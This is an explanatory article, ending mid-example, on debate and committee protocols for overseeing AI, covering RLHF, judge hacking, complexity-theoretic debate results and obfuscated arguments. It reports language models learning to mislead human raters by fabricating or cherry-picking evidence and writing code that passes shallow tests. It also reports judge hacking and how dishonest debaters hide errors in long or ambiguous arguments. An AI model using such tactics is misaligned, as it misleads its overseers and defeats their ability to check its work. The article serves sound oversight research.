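# Debate and committee protocols for overseeing AI systems and auditing their decisions

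## What oversight by debate and by committee means

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor could not fully check alone. Debate and committee protocols are two approaches to it. In a debate protocol, AI agents argue about an answer in front of a judge. In a committee protocol, several agents divide the work of reaching a decision, or several judges vote on it. In both approaches, a person relies on AI systems to help check AI systems, and most of the research is about when that reliance is safe.

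### Work that nobody can check in full

The problem is easier when a mechanical check exists, as it does in formal mathematics. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code in a proof that its model Claude began in August 2026, which is too much for any person to read. But the proof is written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step and, according to Live Science, flag any it cannot accept. The overseer only has to read the statement of the final theorem and the definitions behind it.

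A proof in ordinary mathematical prose offers no such shortcut. In an interview clip that traeai (2026) reposted, the mathematician Daniel Litt described a claimed 800-page AI-generated proof of a major result in algebraic geometry. Litt had not read it and had found no error, but he was still sure it was wrong. He may well be right, but he based his judgment on how unlikely such a proof seemed, not on anything in its steps.

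Software falls in between, since tests catch some errors and miss others. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) relays figures from Meta showing that, over a year, lines of code per change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours declined. Many companies already respond by using more AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. It is not clear that this helps. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company that found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. This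 does not prove the tools useless, since the teams with the worst backlogs may be the quickest to adopt them, but adding a second model does not by itself amount to oversight.

With a recommendation, such as which applicant to hire or which research direction to fund, there is often no mechanical check at all.

### Why approval makes a poor reward

Common training methods reward a model based on people's judgments of its work, even when those people cannot check the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both.

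In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The experimenters knew the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer, but hid it from the judges. After training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

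The models learned to mislead people without being instructed to. They fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried reviewer would try. The experimenters had partly built in the programming result, because they rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for what people check. But the models also learned to mislead on the question task, where the rewards were learned from real human judgments.

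Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a model whose verdicts serve as the reward, but this does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When no model argued against the solutions, the reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers peaked and then fell. The model was *judge hacking*, which means winning approval through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. An overseer without the correct answers, which the researchers had, would have seen only the rising reward.

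### The roles

Debate and committee protocols are meant to give the overseer an informed opponent of the AI being overseen, or at least a second opinion. The *judge*, human or model, gives the verdict. *Debaters* are the agents that argue before the judge, usually for different answers. Many recent protocols instead use a *proposer*, which gives an answer, and a *critic*, which assesses or attacks it. Protocols differ in how much freedom they give the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a protocol in which the critic may agree with the proposer. In the training game of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward rises as the judge's confidence in the solution falls.

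To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. They described this as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the judge hears from a single expert who knows more and may be lying. Elasky and colleagues prefer *open consultancy*, in which the agent defends its own answer. The choice affects how to interpret a result, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer can lower the judge's accuracy and make debate look better by comparison.

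A *panel* is several judges who decide the same question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used panels of three to seven judges, some voting independently and some deliberating first. A *committee* is several agents with different jobs who together produce one decision. For example, one might gather evidence, another draft a recommendation, and a third check the draft against policy. Researchers use these terms loosely. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) calls two or three models discussing opinion questions a committee, although they all have the same job.

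### Two different things called debate

The word "debate" is used for two different procedures. In *judged debate*, agents argue and a separate judge gives the verdict. In *group discussion*, agents show one another their answers and revise them, without a separate judge. Many papers call group discussion "multi-agent debate", and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) gives "multi-agent deliberation" as another name for it.

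*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential form of group discussion. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and updates its own, and the process repeats. One example asks how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another 595, which is correct (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the other solution, the mistaken copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 85.0%, against 77.0% for a single copy and 81.0% for a majority vote without discussion. These figures come from a 2023 ChatGPT model and are now dated.

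No participant in that procedure has the job of deciding whether 595 is right. The copies stop when they agree, and an overseer who could not do the sum learns only that they agreed. In judged debate, the question is whether an overseer who could neither produce nor verify the answer alone can pick the right one after hearing both sides. The measure of success for group discussion is therefore the accuracy of the group's final answer. For judged debate, it is the accuracy of the judge's verdict compared with the same judge's accuracy without the debate.

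So the gains Du and colleagues found are not evidence for judged debate, nor is a finding that discussion fails to beat a simple vote evidence against it. Researchers easily confuse the two purposes. Qian separates them clearly, but the same paper's introduction cites a judged-debate experiment by Kenton and others (2024) as evidence that debate does not reliably beat a single well-prompted model.

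### The 2018 proposal

Judged debate as a method of oversight goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In the game it describes, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

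Everything rests on one claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, an agent that wants to win does best by telling the truth, because its opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations for and against each place. Each side picks the objection most damaging to the other, and the judge follows that single line until one side has nothing left to say. (The paper backs this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect play lets a limited judge settle questions far beyond what it could check directly.)

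Irving and colleagues also considered a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge can check by logic without knowing what the terms mean. Alice cannot switch to a different lemma when she is losing, because she has committed to the location of the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They treated the central claim as an empirical one, and worried that people might simply side with whatever they already believed, or lose track of a long exchange.

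Language models of 2018 could not hold such a debate, so the one experiment in the paper used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise a digit from four or six pixels, picked at random from the non-blank part of the image. Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named its digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Afterwards, the judge compared its scores for the two digits. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

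Irving and colleagues used a search procedure instead of training the debaters. It chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge, which comes close to perfect play. To make the task hard for the honest debater, they ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. They also tried a variant in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

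| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | After debate, liar not committed to a digit | After debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater had the advantage in every version, but with four pixels most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a story in advance. A liar who can adapt the story to the evidence already revealed is much harder to beat.

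The experiment gives the idea only limited support. It compared debate with random pixels, not with consultancy, so it cannot separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of letting someone who sees the whole image choose the evidence. Every pixel was also genuine, whereas a debater working in prose can invent a fact or misdescribe a source. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Later experiments have used text, first with human debaters (in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy) and then with language models.

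### Three uses, and what each one requires

An overseer may use a debate or a committee to reach one decision, to generate training rewards, or to produce a decision that others can audit. Evidence that is good enough for one of these purposes can be far too weak for another.

For a single decision, such as whether to merge a program or accept a proof, the overseer has to establish that this kind of judge is more accurate with the protocol than without it on similar questions with known answers. The gain can depend on the kind of judge. Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings. A company that tested its protocol with staff as judges and then switched to a cheap model would have no evidence that the protocol makes that model more accurate.

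When verdicts serve as training rewards, the debate shapes the model and need not run at all once training is over. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is then too weak a test, because the model will search for whatever the judge gets wrong. The judge has to stay accurate under that pressure. The two kinds of error also have different costs: as Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would need to defend in order to call a system safe on the strength of debate training:

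1. Training has come close to the point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a stated limit during deployment, given that training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome in the place where the system works.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. The fourth claim is about the deployment, not the debate, so even an excellent protocol does not establish it.

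*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as a property of the system, which must produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to work out what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Whether a decision is auditable therefore depends on the evidence that survives, whether or not the decision was correct. The overseer must establish that someone who was not there could reconstruct the decision and find any mistake.

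A transcript of the arguments is not enough to show whether the members of a committee reconsidered their answers. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, and varied the mix of models and the tone they were told to take. Under friendly instructions, between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the mix of models. Under hostile instructions, between 9.5% and 19.3% did. Yet in every configuration, the models kept their initial answer in more than 90% of comparisons. The objections an auditor would find in such a transcript mostly reflect the tone the models were told to take.

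## Reducing a hard question to one a judge can check

In the 2018 long-proof example, the debaters narrowed their dispute to a single inference that the judge could check. This kind of narrowing is easiest to follow in a computation, where every step obeys a fixed rule.

### Halving the disputed stretch

Suppose a computation starts from a four-digit number and applies the same rule 1,024 times: square the number and keep the last four digits. Alice and Bob agree on the starting number. Alice states the final number, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can square one number but does not have time to do it 1,024 times.

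Alice must now state the number after step 512. If Bob accepts it, they agree about the start of the second half and disagree about its end, so the dispute moves to that half. If he rejects it, the dispute moves to the first half. They then do the same with the 512 steps that remain. The table shows a debate in which Alice's numbers are true up to step 700 and false from step 701 on.

| Round | Alice states the number after step | Bob's reply | Stretch still in dispute |
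|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | accepts | 700 to 704 |
| 9 | 702 | rejects | 700 to 702 |
| 10 | 701 | rejects | 700 to 701 |

One step is left to check. Suppose both debaters agree that the number after step 700 is 4,321, and Alice says the next one is 1,047. The judge squares 4,321, gets 18,671,041, and sees that the next number should be 1,041, so Alice loses.

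Alice would also have been caught if she had given different false numbers. As long as Bob accepts true numbers and rejects false ones, the disputed stretch always begins with a true number and ends with a false one. When the stretch has shrunk to a single step, that step must break the rule. If Alice had been honest throughout, Bob could not have found a step that broke the rule. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so about a million steps take 20 rounds, and the judge still checks one step.

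Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for simulations and adapt it to counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, of which 15 are no larger than 50. This implies that there are 11 between 51 and 100, but there are only 10. Bob picks that range, Alice splits her count again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number, even if the original range was too large for anyone to count.

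The halving procedure does not work for every question. If each step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random events so that no single step looks implausible, even though the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues point out that fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but they doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game. They are also unsure how well debate handles conclusions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the parts simply add up, but may not if they combine in a more complicated way.

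### The same procedure as a game

Complexity theorists study this kind of contest using formulas in which "there is" alternates with "for all". Here is a small example, in which each variable is either true or false:

∃x ∀y ∃z [(x or y) and (z differs from y)]

In words, there is an x such that, for all y, there is a z that makes the part in brackets true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains how to turn such a formula into a game between two players, Verifier and Falsifier. Verifier chooses the "there is" variables and tries to make the bracketed part true, while Falsifier chooses the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. They choose in the order the variables appear.

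Verifier should set x to true first. Falsifier then picks y, Verifier sets z to the opposite of y, and both conditions hold. If Verifier sets x to false instead, Falsifier sets y to false and wins, because "x or y" now fails. The formula is still true, so this loss shows only that Verifier played badly.

The true side wins under optimal play because Verifier can keep a true formula true until no variables are left. If the remaining formula is true on Verifier's turn, at least one choice leaves a true formula, and Verifier can make that choice. If it is true on Falsifier's turn, every choice leaves a true formula, so Falsifier cannot make it false. By the same reasoning, Falsifier can always win if the formula starts out false.

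In a debate, the debaters choose statements instead of single true-or-false values, and the judge evaluates what is left at the end. The halving procedure has the same form. Alice is right about the final number if *there is* a midpoint she can state such that, *for all* halves Bob can pick, the half is correct.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

The theorem concerns three classes of problem:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Theorists call this polynomial time.
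- **NP** contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a large number has a factor below some limit, but once somebody names the factor, a single division confirms it.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether an alternating formula is true is one of the hardest problems in this class.

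P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before.

Irving and colleagues compare complexity classes with kinds of supervision. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P. If an agent supplies evidence that the judge can check, the judge can settle questions in NP. They prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to rewrite every PSPACE problem as an alternating formula. The debaters play the formula as a game, and the judge evaluates the result.

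The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning move. In the halving example, if Bob accepts one false midpoint, the remaining stretch may contain no error, and Alice can win. If Bob judges each midpoint correctly 99% of the time, he gets through ten rounds without a mistake only about 90% of the time. With limited computing power, an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the work needed to find it when human judgement is a black box.

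The judge must also answer the final question without error. Under the theorem, the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, but a real overseer has to work with the people or models available. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it to suggest that debate works when the judge meets some standard, which people may or may not meet.

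### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge could still have a great deal to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little the judge needs to read. It considers yes-or-no questions about an input of *n* bits, which both debaters know. The judge can look up individual bits of the input or the debate transcript, and can choose each lookup based on the results of earlier ones. The *Debate Query Complexity* of a question is the smallest number of lookups with which some protocol guarantees that the honest debater can win. It does not include the length of the transcript, which can be enormous.

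Suppose a circuit of 1,024 logic gates, each combining two bits into one, can answer a question. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be such a gate. The judge reads 13 bits, of which 10 give the number of the gate Bob named (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and three give that gate's output and two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *cross-examination*. It replaces the ten rounds of halving with one very long statement and one objection.

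If the answer depends on every one of the *n* input bits, the judge also needs at least log₂(*n*) lookups. The judge must be able to reach all *n* positions, but each lookup has two possible results, so a judge who makes ℓ lookups can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates.

To extend the result to PSPACE, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. They start from a debate of the 2018 kind. Alice writes out every step of the computation that the judge would have done at the end, and Bob names a faulty step. If that computation needs *n*³ gates, the judge reads about 3 × log₂(*n*) bits. They also prove the converse, so the questions that a judge can settle with a number of lookups proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. (This is PSPACE with the addition of a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.)

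The number of lookups that Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee depends on the size of the judge's computation. For an input of a million bits and a computation of 10¹² gates, the guarantee is 43 lookups, which is still small. They say that an input of this length would need only around 20 lookups, however complex the problem, but that is too optimistic as a general figure because 20 is their lower bound, log₂ of a million.

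Brown-Cohen and colleagues also write that earlier work had not analysed how many bits the judge must read, but *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) had studied a very similar question. In that paper's version, the debaters write their arguments in a redundant code, and the judge reads a few bits chosen at random. A constant number of bits is enough for any problem in PSPACE, however long the debate. The two results are compatible because Condon and colleagues don't count the judge's lookups of the input and allow a bounded chance of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when those lookups count too, random choices reduce the total very little.

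Neither count measures how hard a check is for a person. The last check in cross-examination is a single logic gate, whereas a debate in prose might end with the judge deciding whether a source supports a claim, which could take an expert days. People also make mistakes, and a judge who misread each of the 13 bits 1% of the time would misread at least one in about one debate in eight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the one who carries out the checks, so its guarantees depend on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgements and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems.

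### Whether debaters can learn to play well

The guarantees so far assume that debaters already know how to win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that training may never find an honest winning strategy even if one exists. They also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people should be understood as computing power. No physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of PSPACE problems, and systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, probably succeed because they have learned regularities in nature.

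Earlier researchers knew about the gap. Irving and colleagues worried that two agents might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) justifies training by self-play by arguing that the honest side has the higher expected payoff, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a successful protocol by the answers given at equilibrium. Neither argument shows that training reaches the intended strategies. Buhl and colleagues list guarantees about exploration during training as a separate requirement. Lechner and colleagues add a model in which one can count the errors made during training.

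In the model, questions arrive one at a time. The proposer predicts yes or no, the proposer and the critic exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters do not know how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known set of possible judges. A judge is *valid* if, for every question, there is exactly one answer that the proposer can successfully defend no matter how the critic replies. That answer counts as the truth, and a *mistake* is a prediction that differs from it. The debaters never find out which predictions were mistakes. They see only the verdicts, and even a valid judge can give the wrong verdict after a badly argued debate.

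Lechner and colleagues first suppose that the debaters cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. They define a *debate learning dimension* using a tree of possible histories. The branches are the debaters' possible predictions and arguments, and an adversary picks the questions and verdicts, which must always be consistent with at least one judge in the set. For a path *q* through the tree and a possible truth *h*, let *m*(*h*, *q*) be the number of mistakes. Then:

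dimension = largest value, over all trees, of min over *q* of max over *h* of *m*(*h*, *q*)

We take the minimum because the debaters steer towards the least damaging path, and the maximum because the truth may be whichever remaining possibility makes them most wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that this number equals the smallest mistake bound that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomising. If it is infinite, they cannot guarantee any finite bound.

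The results for opposing debaters look worse for the usual form of debate. In one example, the proposer has two possible arguments about a single question. If it uses the good one, the judge gives the true answer. Otherwise, the critic chooses the verdict. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and keeps them until it loses. A critic that always concedes leaves the proposer stuck on a wrong answer with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds is at least *T*/4. If the critic always objects, the expected number is at most 1.5.

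The conceding critic counts as optimal here only because Lechner and colleagues define the standard objective by each critic's worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer always has an unanswerable argument, so all critics tie. A critic rewarded for winning actual rounds would have a strong incentive to start objecting. The example is a good argument against rating critics by their worst case, but it does not show that training opponents against each other fails.

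Lechner and colleagues propose *regret* as a better objective. The critic's regret is the number of rounds it lost that it could have won, and the proposer's is the number it lost. The total number of mistakes can never exceed the sum of the two, so opposing debaters are guaranteed to produce few mistakes if both regrets stay small. But an overseer cannot determine the critic's regret from its win record, because the critic loses both when it misses a refutation and when it faces an unanswerable argument.

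Even with regret as the objective, there is an example in which opposing debaters make *T*/2 mistakes and cooperating ones make at most one. The example mixes one easy question, whose answer any debate reveals, with an endless supply of others on which the proposer cannot avoid losing half the time. Since those other questions already fix the worst case, a proposer that guesses at random on the easy question forever still counts as optimal. A proposer that remembered the first verdict would do better on the easy question and no worse elsewhere. The result therefore also depends on a tie between these two strategies, and gives little reason to think that opponents generally learn more slowly. The comparison also favours cooperation by assuming debaters that already want to avoid mistakes, which an overseer without the correct answers cannot directly reward.

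The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying, because they hold even for cooperating debaters. If the dimension is *d* and the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. In the example that proves this, the true answer may be "yes", but only one of 4*d* arguments can establish it. The debaters search for that argument, and an adversary reverses the verdict the first *k* times they find it. With *d* = 10, twenty wrong verdicts lead to about 200 expected mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, *k* wrong labels cause roughly *k* mistakes plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that keeps the expected number below 16*kd*.

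An adversary that suppresses exactly the decisive argument is an extreme assumption, although a judge who could not follow that argument would have much the same effect. Judge errors at random times can also cause failure. In another example, the same answer is correct for every question, and the judge gives it after three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Cooperating debaters who argue at random and predict the most common past verdict make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. Now suppose the judge gives the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments. The verdict is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so it carries no information about the correct answer, and no strategy does better than guessing.

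## Keeping a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a long argument

In the halving procedure, Bob has to know which half contains the error. The 2018 theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he always knows. OpenAI researchers staged debates between people in 2019 and 2020 and found that honest debaters often could not tell where an argument went wrong, which dishonest debaters could exploit.

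### Debates about physics problems

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, had two people who understood a physics problem argue in front of a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In one question, the judge had to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The researchers wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

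Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the debate away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers then introduced a stricter format. Each debater made two to four short claims, the other side objected to particular claims, and the next round covered only one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the debate based on the last round.

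Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and its air together or only the ice that remains, and displacement increases only under the second meaning. The debater could use that meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the first to defend the claim about spilling. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the honest debater had little space to explain this.

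The remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot adapt its answer. If the copies always define a term the same way, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that definition makes false. If their definitions differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with a language model. For human debaters, the researchers proposed teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the early part of the debate answers the question. In theory, for debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that allows exponentially long proofs.

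Cross-examination does not help when the opponent has no knowledge to reveal. Barnes noticed this while playing both sides of a debate about how far two pipes squirt water. Barnes was confident that, without friction, they squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Questioning the dishonest side would not have helped, because it did not know where the error was either.

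### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated argument problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. It is really the product of two large primes, and Bob has run a fast test that shows it is not prime without finding the factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which, because searching a single range would take months.

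Bob can only pick a range at random, and he finds the error once in 1,000 tries on average. Repeated halving does no better, because he would have to guess the correct half ten times in a row. After 1,000 separate debates with random picks, there is still a 37% chance that none exposed the error. A heavy penalty for getting caught would not solve this, since it would apply only about once in every 1,000 training debates.

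Now suppose the number really is prime, and Alice makes the same 1,000 claims honestly. A dishonest Bob says there must be an error somewhere but he cannot find it. The judge checks one range and finds no factor. The judge would have seen the same result 99.9% of the time when Alice was lying. If the judge trusts arguments in which nobody has found an error, Alice gets away with lying, but if the judge distrusts them, she loses even when she is honest.

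Barnes and Christiano give a similar example, but they do not expect this kind of argument to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a flaw in the theory behind the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and nothing obvious distinguished these from honest arguments. Two honest arguments already had about 30 statements each when they were less than half written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

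To hide an error in a long argument, a dishonest debater starts with the answer to defend and picks a relevant subclaim that would support it but has about a 50% chance of being false if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those statements in the same way. Each repetition lowers the chance that any particular statement is the false one, and the debater never needs to know where the error is.

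This evidence comes from a small group that built and examined its own arguments and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its errors, which is the case when the argument is short or when it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion.

### Doubly-efficient debate

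Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one way to address the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They require Alice to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. A step may be a calculation or a question of judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict how people would answer such questions, and the judge can ask actual people.

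Suppose the argument takes *T* steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater's effort grows no faster than *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

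Alice can no longer hide an error among her 1,000 ranges, because she would have to write out the search of every range. She can submit an argument only if she can complete those searches, in which case she would find the factor and Bob could check her work with similar effort.

People often disagree about questions of judgement, so the researchers also let the answer to a step be the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. In one example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and states a 75% probability that a person would call a certain study flawed. A random draw must then decide whether the review treats the study as flawed. As in the simulations with random steps, Alice must not be able to choose the outcome.

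To prevent this, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If Alice's number is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.91, the result is 0.53. That is below 0.75, so the review treats the study as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. If Bob thinks the 75% figure is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

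Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that changing each probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. These errors will barely change the share of people who said yes, so the theorem is useful for questions like that one. But they make the number of yes answers about equally likely to be odd or even, so the theorem is useless for questions that depend on which it is.

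The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating them raises that figure. The number of human judgements the judge needs is proportional to *K*² and does not depend on *T*, but it can still be enormous. With the sample size in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A practical version would have to use much rougher estimates than the proof does.

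The more basic limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano had similarly argued that human experts can be justifiably confident in many answers they could not prove step by step to a layperson.

### Prover-estimator debate

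In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the same three researchers returned to arguments too long to write out. Alice, the *prover*, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works, and everyone agrees that this is true if at least two of three trials were sound and found an effect. In fact all three were and did, but Bob tries to make Alice lose. The debate goes as follows:

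1. Alice states that the claim is true. Bob gives it a probability of 40%.
2. Alice says that 40% is too low, and presents three subclaims, one for each trial.
3. Bob gives the subclaims probabilities of 80%, 80% and 50%, and treats them as independent. Together, they imply an 80% chance that at least two are true.
4. Alice earns points for the gap between 80% and 40%, because she correctly predicted its direction. She would have lost points if Bob's new estimates had implied less than 40%.
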